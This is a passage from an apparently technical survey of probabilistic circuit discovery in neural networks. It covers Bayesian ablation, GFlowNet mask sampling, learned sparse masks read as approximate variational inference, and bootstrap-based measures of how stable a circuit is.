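| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| very large | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

At $\beta = 2$ and a prior of 0.2, the rule returns all three components, and the circuit works. But raising $\beta$ does not always help. If the network had three interchangeable components instead of two, with the same prior, none of them would have a posterior probability above 0.41 at any value of $\beta$, so the rule would not include them.

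Shapley values, which come from game theory, also summarise many ablations. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses them to divide a network's performance among its units, by averaging what each unit adds to different subsets of the others. In the three-component network, C would receive 0.30 of the 0.45 gain in accuracy, and A and B would receive 0.075 each. These values have a clear meaning but, like inclusion probabilities, they don't show that A and B can replace each other.

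### Bayesian ablation

*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) computes a posterior over masks for a small trained network. The network is a psychological model of how people use the same knowledge in different contexts. It takes one of 350 animals and one of 36 tasks as input, and predicts which of 2,896 features apply. Each task corresponds to one class of features, such as an animal's behaviour or its internal parts. For "elephant" and the category task, for example, the output should include "is an animal".

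The task input passes through a layer of 24 units with values between 0 and 1, and this layer steers the rest of the network towards the relevant features. The masks cover only these units, so a "circuit" here is a set of units in one layer, without edges. Ablation sets a unit to zero. Zero is a less arbitrary choice here than in most networks, because the researchers had also trained this one to predict no features when the whole task layer is zero.

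The researchers tested each of the 16.8 million masks on all 350 animals for every task, which took nearly 100 GPU-hours. Since they left no mask or animal untested, these exact posteriors contain no uncertainty about untested cases. They describe how performance varies across masks, as the probabilities for the three-component network do.

The researchers scored the network by the geometric mean of two rates, the share of present features that it predicts and the share of absent features that it leaves out. This gives 0% to a network that predicts no features, which would score well on plain accuracy because most features don't apply to most animals.

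### Odds in place of probabilities

Nam and colleagues first defined the posterior using this score as the likelihood and a uniform prior. They found the result too flat to be useful, since a mask that scores 0.95 is only about twice as probable as one that scores 0.5. They therefore replaced the score with its odds, which makes the better mask 19 times as probable.

They also considered treating the network's 350 × 2,896 = 1,013,600 predictions as independent trials. With that many trials, a few nearly perfect masks share all the probability. For example, if the evidence is that every prediction was right, a mask with 99.9% accuracy becomes more than $10^{440}$ times as probable as one with 99.8%. Such certainty would be unjustified because the predictions are not independent, since animals with feathers usually also have wings.

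The odds version is no longer Bayes' rule for the event "the answer is correct". With a uniform prior, the odds are proportional to

$$\frac{P(m \mid \text{correct})}{P(m \mid \text{incorrect})}$$

which measures how much more common a mask is among successes than among failures. It is a legitimate generalised posterior, but its probabilities depend on the choice of loss and on $\beta = 1$. Squared odds would be equally legitimate and would give different numbers. Even the version without odds was not strictly Bayesian, because the geometric mean of two rates is not the probability of a correct answer.

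The researchers justify using odds by the results they produce. They measured the distance between two tasks' mask distributions as the number of units that would have to be switched to turn one distribution into the other. With odds, these distances had a correlation of 0.89 with cosine similarity, a standard comparison of the tasks' activation vectors. With plain scores, the correlation was 0.66. This is a reason to consider the odds useful, but it isn't independent confirmation of the method, because the researchers chose the odds partly for their agreement with cosine similarity.

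### What the entropies measure

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. A unit that doesn't matter appears in about half of the sampled masks, so its entropy is close to the maximum of 1 bit. Entropy is close to 0 for a unit that the task needs, which appears in almost every mask, and for a unit that interferes, which appears in almost none. Nam and colleagues define a unit's importance as 1 minus its entropy. Importance had a correlation of 0.661 with the unit's activation, but many strongly active units had low importance, so activation alone would have been misleading for these units.

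Summing the importance of all 24 units measures how widely a task is spread over the layer. Tasks the network learned earlier tended to use more units. The order of learning correlated at 0.746 with the summed entropies and at 0.573 with the total activation.

To detect interactions between units, the researchers compared the entropy of whole masks with the sum of the single-unit entropies:

$$\Delta H = 1 - \frac{H(m)}{\sum_i H(m_i)}$$

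$\Delta H$ is 0 if the units are independent. Its average was 4.62%, and Nam and colleagues conclude from this that the representations are mostly modular. But $\Delta H$ can be only a few percent even when an interaction determines whether the network works. In the three-component network, with odds weights and a uniform prior, C has an importance of 0.65 and A and B have 0.06 each, although the network fails if both A and B are removed. $\Delta H$ is 7.8% there, and adding 21 irrelevant units to make 24 would reduce it to 0.7%.

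The mask distributions also show how well someone could guess the task from knowing only which units were intact when the network succeeded. Knowing about a single unit typically removed about 4.21% of the uncertainty about the task, while knowing the whole mask removed 82.6% on average. With 36 equally likely tasks, that leaves as much uncertainty as a choice between 31 tasks in the first case and fewer than two in the second. Nam and colleagues conclude that the network represents tasks with ensembles of units. But many weak, independent clues could account for the difference without the units interacting, since twenty-four separate clues of 4% each add up to about 100%.

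### Sampling masks with a GFlowNet

At the same speed, a layer of 34 units would take about 100,000 GPU-hours, so larger networks need an approximation. The usual approximation is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves from mask to mask in small steps and visits better masks more often. Nam and colleagues argue that MCMC would explore masks slowly, because changing one unit can greatly alter performance and units depend on each other. They didn't include MCMC in their comparison.

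Instead they used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a neural network that learns to build an object step by step, so that each finished object appears with a probability proportional to its reward. As Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise reward, whereas a GFlowNet is trained to reproduce the whole distribution. Khadka used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent to search for a good circuit, rather than a representative sample of circuits, by removing edges from a language model's graph for a faithfulness reward.

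The sampler of Nam and colleagues starts with all units intact. At each step it either ablates a unit or stops, and its reward is the odds of the final mask. In the three-component network, an ideal sampler that treats all orders of ablation alike would stop immediately with probability 0.31, ablate A or B with probability 0.33 each, and ablate C with probability 0.04. After ablating B, it would stop with probability 0.93. It would produce AC with probability 0.33 × 0.93 = 0.31, which matches its posterior probability of 19/62.

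Training teaches the sampler these probabilities without computing the whole distribution. Let $m'$ be the mask $m$ with one more unit ablated, and let $R$ be the reward. The target is

$$R(m')\,P_B(m \mid m')\,P(\text{stop} \mid m) = R(m)\,P_F(m' \mid m)\,P(\text{stop} \mid m')$$

where $P_F$ is the probability of the forward step and $P_B$ is a second learned distribution, over which mask came before $m'$. The training loss is the square of the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. If the equation holds for every such pair, the sampler draws masks exactly in proportion to their rewards. Each equation involves only two masks, so training never needs the sum over all 16.8 million.

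The GFlowNet used about 1% of the computation of the exact method. Nam and colleagues drew 100,000 masks from it and compared them with the exact posterior. They then did the same with 100,000 masks drawn from the exact posterior itself, to see how much error comes from sampling alone. On a plot the two were hard to tell apart, but statistical tests found differences for most of the 36 tasks:

| Measure of agreement | Tasks where the GFlowNet's average was within the exact sample's 95% interval | Tasks where the two intervals overlapped |
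|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 10 | 16 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 6 | 15 |
| Wasserstein distance | 3 | 5 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version of the KL divergence, and the Wasserstein distance is the measure based on switching units. These results all come from one trained copy of the network, whereas the entropy results come from ten. The errors are small, but the researchers could measure them only because they had the exact posterior, which nobody will have for a large network. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the training loss to the error in the sampled distribution, which might eventually provide another check.

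Nam and colleagues expect the sampler to become harder to train as the number of units grows, because longer sequences make it harder to tell which early choices led to a good mask. *Trajectory balance* (2022) proposes a different training loss to reduce this problem. Nam and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one model on one dataset, and that abstract measures such as $\Delta H$ are difficult to validate. That model has a separate layer for the task, which made it a convenient first test, but language models have no such layer.

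### Objections to a uniform prior

Giving every mask the same prior probability implies a strong belief about circuit size. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, point out that with $m$ variables, the number included under this prior has a mean of $m/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}/2$. For 24 units, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 2.4. For the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, they are 16,000 and 89, whereas ACDC's circuit for completing years had 68 edges. An irrelevant edge keeps its prior inclusion probability of 0.5, so a posterior value of 0.5 is a sign that the edge doesn't matter, and a typical circuit drawn from the posterior would contain about half of all the irrelevant edges.

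The uniform prior also doesn't protect against false positives as the number of candidates grows. In a regression simulation with 10 real effects and 90 irrelevant variables, Scott and Berger found that this prior gave 10 of the irrelevant variables inclusion probabilities above 50%. When they instead gave each possible subset size the same total probability, divided equally among the subsets of that size, there were no false positives, but the inclusion probability of one real effect fell from 99% to 34%.

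That alternative suits circuits less well. The whole network is the only mask of its size, so it receives all the prior probability assigned to that size, and it always reproduces its own behaviour. With 24 units, its prior probability would be 2,024 times that of any particular three-unit circuit. In the three-component network, the probability of ABC would rise from 0.31 to 0.56, although AC and BC work equally well with fewer parts. A fixed prior inclusion probability such as 0.2 favours small circuits, but the researcher has to justify the number, and the 0.5 rule returned C alone under this prior. Researchers who train a mask by gradient descent make a similar choice when they penalise size.

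### Bayesian causal discovery

The use of GFlowNets for mask posteriors comes from Bayesian causal discovery, where the graph is unknown. Deleu and colleagues infer from measurements of several variables which ones depend directly on which others. Their sampler starts with an empty graph and adds one edge at a time, leaving out any edge that would create a cycle. The reward is $P(G)\,P(D \mid G)$, the prior of the graph $G$ times the likelihood of the data $D$. The likelihood comes from a probability model of how the variables depend on each other, so the target distribution is an ordinary posterior with no $\beta$ to choose.

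Observations may not determine the graph. If X and Y are correlated, X may influence Y or Y may influence X. Zinage (2026), in *SVI-DAG*, notes that observational data may identify the true graph only up to a class of graphs that imply the same conditional independencies. A trained neural network doesn't have this ambiguity, because its architecture fixes the possible connections and their directions, and researchers can intervene on any component. They want to know which connections a behaviour depends on.

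Dependence between edges is a problem in both fields. Zinage criticises methods that treat edges as independent, because they have difficulty representing a posterior with several separate peaks. With a prior of 0.2, the three-component network's posterior has two such peaks, at AC and BC. To represent posteriors like this, SVI-DAG uses a learned transformation that makes the edge probabilities depend on each other.

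*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from causal discovery to circuits but doesn't compute a posterior. Its method, CircuitLasso, predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of those of a few earlier components, and treats the non-zero weights as edges. It uses only recorded activations, with no ablation or patching, and returns one circuit per task. In causal discovery, the part that such an equation can't predict usually represents random noise. Yin and colleagues stress that here it is the error from approximating a nonlinear network with a linear formula, because the activations are deterministic. A Bayesian version that treated this error as independent noise could become more certain with more activations, even if the linear formula was wrong.

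## Learned masks as approximate Bayesian inference

Nam, Campbell and colleagues computed a posterior over masks for 24 units, whereas other researchers have trained single masks for language models with millions of edges. The objective used to train a single mask lacks only one term needed to approximate a posterior, but without that term the trained mask gives little information about uncertainty.

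### Training a mask by gradient descent

Gradient descent changes numbers in small steps, so it can't directly train a mask value that jumps between 0 and 1. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, found a way around this while working on network compression. They train a number $\theta_i$ for each component and use it to generate random mask values. At each training step they draw $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

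$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} + \theta_i}{T}\right), \qquad m_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s_i - 0.1)\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function and $T$ is a constant called the temperature, which they set to 2/3. The value $s_i$ always lies strictly between 0 and 1. The second formula stretches this range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it, so mask values of exactly 0 and exactly 1 also occur. The result is the hard concrete distribution.

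For example, with $\theta_i = 0$, a draw of $u_i = 0.6$ gives a mask value of 0.68, and a draw of 0.9 gives exactly 1. Over many draws, 17% of the values are 0, another 17% are 1, and the rest lie in between. At $\theta_i = 3$, 80% of the values are exactly 1 and only 1% are 0.

The random draw doesn't depend on $\theta_i$, so the loss under a sampled mask has an ordinary gradient with respect to $\theta_i$. Training minimises

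$$\mathbb{E}[L(m)] + \lambda \sum_i P(m_i \neq 0), \qquad P(m_i \neq 0) = \sigma(\theta_i + T\ln 11)$$

The first term is the average loss over random masks, which Louizos and colleagues estimated using one sampled mask per batch of data. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which $\lambda$ is the amount added for keeping a component.

After training, $\sigma(\theta_i)$ replaces $s_i$, which removes the noise. Circuit researchers then round each mask value to 0 or 1, often with a cut-off of 0.5. A component at this cut-off has $\theta_i = 0$, and its mask was non-zero 83% of the time during training. Rounding can therefore remove components that the network was still partly using.

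### The sparsity penalty and the missing entropy

The generalised posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimises $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[L(m)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,P)$. Variational inference looks for the minimum within a simpler family of distributions. The simplest family for masks gives each component its own inclusion probability $\pi_i$ and treats the components as independent. If every component has prior probability $\rho$, the KL term is

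$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i \left[\pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\rho} + (1-\pi_i)\ln\frac{1-\pi_i}{1-\rho}\right]$$

Separating the parts that contain $\rho$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \;-\; \sum_i H(\pi_i) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

where $H(\pi) = -\pi\ln\pi - (1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)$ is the entropy of one mask value. The first sum charges a fixed price for each component kept, as the sparsity penalty does. The second rewards uncertainty, and the usual training objective leaves it out.

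A prior inclusion probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ nats per included edge (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of zero, so a uniform prior over masks is equivalent to having no sparsity penalty.

Louizos and colleagues also derived their penalty from variational inference, but they trained the weights along with the masks. Their $\lambda$ represents the information that a weight's value carries about the data. They dropped the KL term for the masks, but advise keeping it if uncertainty about the masks matters. In circuit discovery the weights are frozen, so it is more natural to interpret $\lambda$ as prior odds.

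The penalty per edge also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over examples. The 4.6 nats apply when $L$ is the summed negative log-likelihood and $\beta = 1$. If training uses the average loss over $N$ examples, the equivalent penalty is $\lambda = 4.6/N$, which is 0.023 for 200 examples and 0.000046 for 100,000. If a researcher keeps $\lambda$ at 0.023 while enlarging the dataset from 200 to 100,000 examples, there are two possible interpretations. Either the penalty has risen to 2,300 nats per edge, which implies a prior of about $10^{-998}$, or the prior is still 0.01 but the data count as only 200 examples. Without the entropy term, both interpretations lead to the same trained mask, so the assumed prior can't be determined from $\lambda$ alone.

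### Why training settles on one mask

For independent masks with values of 0 or 1, the expected loss is a linear function of any single $\pi_i$ while the others stay fixed. The penalty is linear too. A linear function on the range from 0 to 1 has its minimum at one end, so the best $\pi_i$ is 0 or 1 except in the case of an exact tie. Restoring the entropy changes the best value to

$$\ln\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} = \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + \beta\Delta_i$$

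where $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which keeping component $i$ lowers the expected loss. Take a prior of 0.01 and an edge that saves 5 nats. Its price is 4.6, so training without entropy keeps it with certainty, whereas the full objective gives it a probability of 0.60. An edge that saves 4 nats gets 0 without entropy and 0.36 with it.

Hard concrete masks can still end up at intermediate values because they aren't restricted to 0 and 1 during training. Such a value means the network worked best with the component weakened. It isn't the probability that the component belongs to the circuit.

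Restoring the entropy doesn't remove the assumption of independence. Suppose a behaviour needs at least one of A and B, as in the earlier three-component network, and each has a prior of 0.2. If masks with neither are ruled out, the posterior probability is 0.44 for A alone, 0.44 for B alone and 0.11 for both, so each component has an inclusion probability of 0.56. An independent distribution with these two probabilities would leave out both components 20% of the time, and the behaviour would fail. Variational inference penalises this so heavily that it gives one component a probability of 1 and the other 0.2. Which component gets the 1 depends on where training starts, so the reported certainty about that component is an artefact of the approximation.

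### From subnetwork probing to Edge Pruning

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used hard concrete masks to find out which linguistic properties BERT, an early Google language model, had learned. They trained masks over individual weights or neurons together with a small output layer. This method, subnetwork probing, scored 86.9 on a test of grammatical structure, compared with 76.7 for the usual approach of training a small extra network on BERT's outputs. When they randomised all of BERT's weights, the scores were 39.8 and 42.8 respectively, so most of the performance came from what BERT had learned. They measured a mask's complexity as one bit per mask value, which is the code length under a prior of 0.5, although their training penalty favours sparser masks.

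In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) put the masks on edges and take the replacement values from a corrupted prompt. They specify how sparse the circuit should be, and training adjusts the penalty per edge to approach that target. The implied prior therefore follows from the chosen circuit size.

They also gave each component its own mask and multiplied it by the masks of its outgoing edges, because it was hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone. The shared mask can remove all of a component's outgoing edges together, so those edges are no longer fully independent. This still can't represent that one of two components should stay when the other is removed.

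On the indirect object identification task with 30 templates, Edge Pruning found circuits in GPT-2 small with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's, at equal faithfulness. The baselines were ACDC and edge attribution patching. This comparison used 200 examples for training and 36,084 others for testing, and a larger run used 100,000 training examples. Edge Pruning also recovered the full circuit in two small transformers compiled from known programs.

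Bhaskar and colleagues found two circuits for Boolean expressions in CodeLlama-13B, one for prompts with instructions and one for prompts with worked examples. Each has about 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million edges. The larger circuit contains 62.7% of the smaller one's edges. Each circuit also performed well on the other's prompts, which suggests a shared mechanism.

Training a mask for every edge is slow. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) first uses attribution patching to select a promising subgraph, and reports a 46% speed-up from doing so. In Bayesian terms, an edge that attribution patching discards has a prior probability of zero, so later evidence can't restore it. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2026) trains masks for units ranging from whole blocks to single neurons, with a separate penalty for each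 level. This is similar to choosing a different prior for each kind of unit.

### DiscoGP and circuits that work alone

*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiscoGP, which masks weights and edges together. During training, DiscoGP rounds each sampled mask value to 0 or 1 but computes the gradient from the unrounded value. The probability that a component stays is exactly $\sigma(\theta_i)$, and the sparsity penalty is the average of these probabilities. DiscoGP therefore fits the derivation above more closely than hard concrete masks do, though both omit the entropy.

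Its objective also has a completeness term, which pushes the network's output toward random guessing once the circuit is removed. If two routes can each produce the behaviour, this term favours keeping both, while the sparsity penalty favours keeping one. A posterior based only on how well the circuit performs would have no completeness term.

Yu and colleagues require a circuit to work when everything else is set to zero. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, where guessing scores 50%, they report:

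| Method | Accuracy of circuit | Weights kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 51.6% | 100% | 2.45% |
| Edge attribution patching | 58.3% | 100% | 3.48% |
| Masks on edges only | 100% | 100% | 2.97% |
| Masks on weights only | 98.4% | 1.87% | 100% |
| DiscoGP | 100% | 1.79% | 2.03% |

Masks on edges alone did much worse than DiscoGP on some grammar tasks. When an adjective separated a determiner from its noun, they scored 50.3%, compared with 95.5% for DiscoGP.

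The comparison disadvantages ACDC and attribution patching, which normally select edges assuming that the others carry values from a corrupted prompt. An earlier version of the work, *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024), defends the stricter test. It reports an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between clean and corrupted edge values on indirect objects, and argues that patched edges still carry much of the original information. But the two prompts share almost all of their content. The information about which name occurs twice may occupy a very small part of each vector, and patching could replace all of it.

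A high score can also come from the training of the mask itself. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied DiscoGP to the speech models HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. As a control, they trained masks on networks with random weights and a random output layer. For HuBERT's architecture the results were:

| Test accuracy | Full trained network | Circuit in trained network | Circuit in random network |
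|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced or unvoiced consonant | 94.1% | 96.9% | 86.5% |
| Which of 15 vowels | 79.8% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| Which of 24 consonants | 78.2% | 79.4% | 57.4% |

Wei and colleagues reasonably take the gap between trained and random networks as evidence that the trained ones contain real circuits. But the random networks had learned nothing, so mask training must have built their solutions by selecting useful weights and edges. The vowel circuit also beat the full network by 9.4 percentage points, so it can't be just a description of what that network does. A posterior over masks would have the same problem if its loss measured only task success. Comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's, including the full network's mistakes, is a better measure of how well the circuit describes the network.

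### IBCircuit and its explicit posterior

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replace the on-off mask with noise. For a component with activation $h$, the network uses

$$\hat h = w\,h + (1-w)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

where $w$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are now the mean and variance of the activation over a batch of prompts. Training keeps the output close to the original while limiting how much information gets through, an approach called the information bottleneck. The cost for one activation value is

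$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\ln(1-w) + \frac{(1-w)^2 - 1}{2} + \frac{w^2(h-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For an activation one standard deviation from its mean, this comes to 0.44 nats at $w = 0.5$ and 2.2 nats at $w = 0.9$, and it grows without limit as $w$ approaches 1. (The paper's summed version of the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, so only the version for single activations is usable.)

Bian and colleagues describe the two distributions in this KL term as the posterior and prior of the circuit, and derive the objective as a variational bound. But the distributions are over noisy activations. A weight of 0.9 means that a component passes on 90% of its signal, not that it has a 90% chance of being in the circuit. The researchers form the final circuit by keeping a chosen number of the highest-weighted components.

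Training needs no corrupted prompts, which is a practical advantage. In GPT-2 small, IBCircuit recovered the known heads for indirect objects better than subnetwork probing, ACDC and attribution patching. On the year-completion task, it was worse than ACDC at recovering known heads, but it found better edge circuits. In GPT-2 XL, which has about 2.2 million edges, its circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges had a higher logit difference than those found by edge attribution patching. In a direct comparison on the year-completion task, Gaussian noise worked better than hard concrete masks for circuits large enough to preserve the model's behaviour.

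The authors' own descriptions of these four methods differ in how probabilistic they are:

| Method | Authors' description | Bayesian interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | A search for a subnetwork, with complexity in bits | Variational objective without the entropy |
| Edge Pruning | Optimisation | The same, with the prior set indirectly by the target size |
| DiscoGP | Pruning, with masks as random variables | The same, with an added completeness term |
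| IBCircuit | Variational bound with a prior and posterior | Approximate inference about noisy activations, not subgraphs |

### Fitting gates under opposite pressures

A component may keep a high mask value because the behaviour needs it, or because nothing pushed the value down. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, separate these cases by training twice. They multiply the output of each attention head $h$ by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, without random sampling, and minimise

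$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \ln P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \ln\frac{G_h}{1-G_h}$$

where $y$ is the correct continuation of prompt $x$. They clip the second term to stop it from dominating. A first fit with $\lambda = 0$ provides a common starting point. From there, one fit with positive $\lambda$ pushes the gates open and gives $G^+$, and another with negative $\lambda$ pushes them shut and gives $G^-$.

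A head that helps stays open in both fits, so its score for helping is $G^-$. A head that hinders stays shut even under pressure to open, so its score for hindering is $1 - G^+$. An irrelevant head opens or shuts depending on the pressure, so its score for irrelevance is $G^+(1-G^-)$. For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.1$ scores 0.1 for helping, 0.05 for hindering and 0.86 for irrelevance.

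The method can be interpreted as Bayesian, though the paper doesn't present it that way. If we ignore the clipping, the extra term is the logarithm of a beta prior on each gate for $\lambda$ between −1 and 1. Each fit is then a search for the most probable gate values under a prior that favours either open or shut gates.

Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on syntax, common sense and mathematics, with ten random seeds for each combination. When they ablated heads in order of their scores, performance fell for helpful heads, barely changed for irrelevant ones and rose for those that hindered, as expected. About 26% of heads scored at least 0.5 for helping with syntax, compared with 53% for mathematics.

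The roles of individual heads were much less stable. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shares of heads that scored at least 0.5 were:

| Task | Helped in at least one run | Helped in all ten | Hindered in at least one run | Hindered in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 67.9% | 1.5% | 51.3% | 0.1% |
| Common sense | 75.4% | 4.5% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Mathematics | 75.1% | 24.6% | 13.8% | 1.3% |

The researchers conclude that these models contain several sufficient circuits with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Because a head could look irrelevant in one fit and helpful in another, they used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits when comparing the scores with heads found by activation patching. The heads found by patching scored significantly higher than the rest.

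They also trained gates to break one form of a task while preserving another. On a held-out task of making singular nouns plural, gates trained to preserve learning from examples reduced accuracy from 98% to 92% when the prompt gave examples, and from 98% to 0% when it gave instructions. Gates trained to preserve instruction following instead reduced accuracy to 0% with examples, but also to 21% with instructions. The two abilities are therefore only partly separable. This is compatible with the large overlap that Edge Pruning found in CodeLlama, because a mask can disable one ability by removing only the parts that the other doesn't need.

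A large gap between $G^+$ and $G^-$ shows that the data don't determine whether a head should stay, but not whether this is because the head does nothing or because another head can replace it. A posterior would distinguish these cases. Suppose two heads each have a prior inclusion probability of 0.2. If both were irrelevant, each would stay at 0.2, and the probability that both are absent would be 0.64. If they were interchangeable and the circuit needed at least one, each would rise to 0.56, and the probability that both are absent would be zero. Repeated fits can suggest that two heads are interchangeable if one is open whenever the other is shut. But the proportion of fits that keep a head isn't its posterior probability, because it depends on how often training reaches each solution.

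## Measuring uncertainty without a posterior

Besides repeating a fit from different starting points, researchers can vary the prompts or the pruning threshold, compare a circuit with random circuits, or prove that a result stays the same within certain limits. None of these methods needs a prior, and most have worked on networks far too large for an exact posterior over masks. Several produce numbers between 0 and 1 that are easy to mistake for posterior probabilities.

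### Circuit discovery as estimation

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. Let $S(e, x, x')$ be the change in the output on a clean prompt $x$ when edge $e$ carries its value from a corrupted prompt $x'$. The target is the average effect over all prompt pairs that represent the behaviour:

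$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\big[S(e,x,x')\big]$$

Researchers estimate $\mu_e$ from a finite dataset and then select the highest-scoring edges. A small error in an estimate can move an edge across the cut-off and change whether it is included in the circuit.

In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, it often exceeded the mean. Some of this variation comes from the network, since an edge can matter more for some sentences than for others. Averaging over prompts also makes the estimated mean more precise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is small for a strong edge but enough to reorder edges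 near the cut-off.

The researchers then ran EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version of attribution patching, on many altered datasets. One alteration was the bootstrap, which resamples the existing prompts with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size. They measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges in either one. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the tasks were indirect objects, year completion and subject-verb agreement.

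| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap, as published | Mean overlap on the five model–task pairs common to all rows |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The published averages aren't fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. The last column leaves that task out.

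Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is surprising because the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. But the circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, they disagreed with the full network on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap and on 15% with new prompts. The two experiments therefore probably differed in more than the resampling, and the bootstrap figure may overstate how much circuits vary from sample to sample.

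Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the mean overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight model–task pairs in their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement reaches 0.8, with the same circuit every time.

The circuits also depended on the method's settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found year-completion circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only 3. Each circuit disagreed with the network on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly more accurate. On the indirect-object task, all seven versions produced circuits that had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the network on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits matched the network so poorly, low overlap between them is weak evidence about the mechanism. When the researchers corrupted prompts by adding noise,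 the circuits also changed with the amount of noise.

Varying several settings at once produced 330 circuits for year completion in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. In the published list of frequencies, four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, although the accompanying text gives the number as seven.

Méloux and colleagues call their bootstrapped circuits a "first approximation" of a posterior over graphs. The approximation covers only the uncertainty from using a limited sample of prompts. They point out that instability doesn't prove the circuit is unidentifiable, because some of the instability may be sampling error that more prompts would reduce.

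Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use the bootstrap to choose edges. They compute each edge's score on $\tau$ resampled datasets and keep the edge if the interval

$$\mu_e \pm z\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lies entirely on one side of a threshold. Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $\tau$ scores, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. This interval is too narrow for its purpose. The standard deviation of bootstrap scores is already an estimate of the sampling error, and dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ makes the interval shrink as the computer draws more resamples from the same data. Suppose an edge has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The usual interval runs from −0.08 to 0.12, so even the sign of the effect is uncertain. With $\tau = 100$, the formula gives 0.01 to 0.03, and the edge passes a threshold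 of zero. The filter may still be a useful way to rank edges, but its 95% isn't the confidence that an edge's average effect has the stated sign.

### Counting how often an edge survives pruning

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, keeps the prompt fixed and varies the pruning. The method starts from one attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly learned features active on the prompt and whose edges are estimates of their direct effects on each other. A setting consists of two thresholds, for the share of influence to keep among the nodes and among the edges. If $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges that survive under setting $b$, the stability of an edge over $B$ settings is

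$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\big[e \in E^{(b)}\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the edge survives and 0 if it doesn't. The consensus circuit contains the edges with $s(e) = 1$. Parekh labels edges with a stability of at least 0.5 but below 1 as contingent, and the rest as noise.

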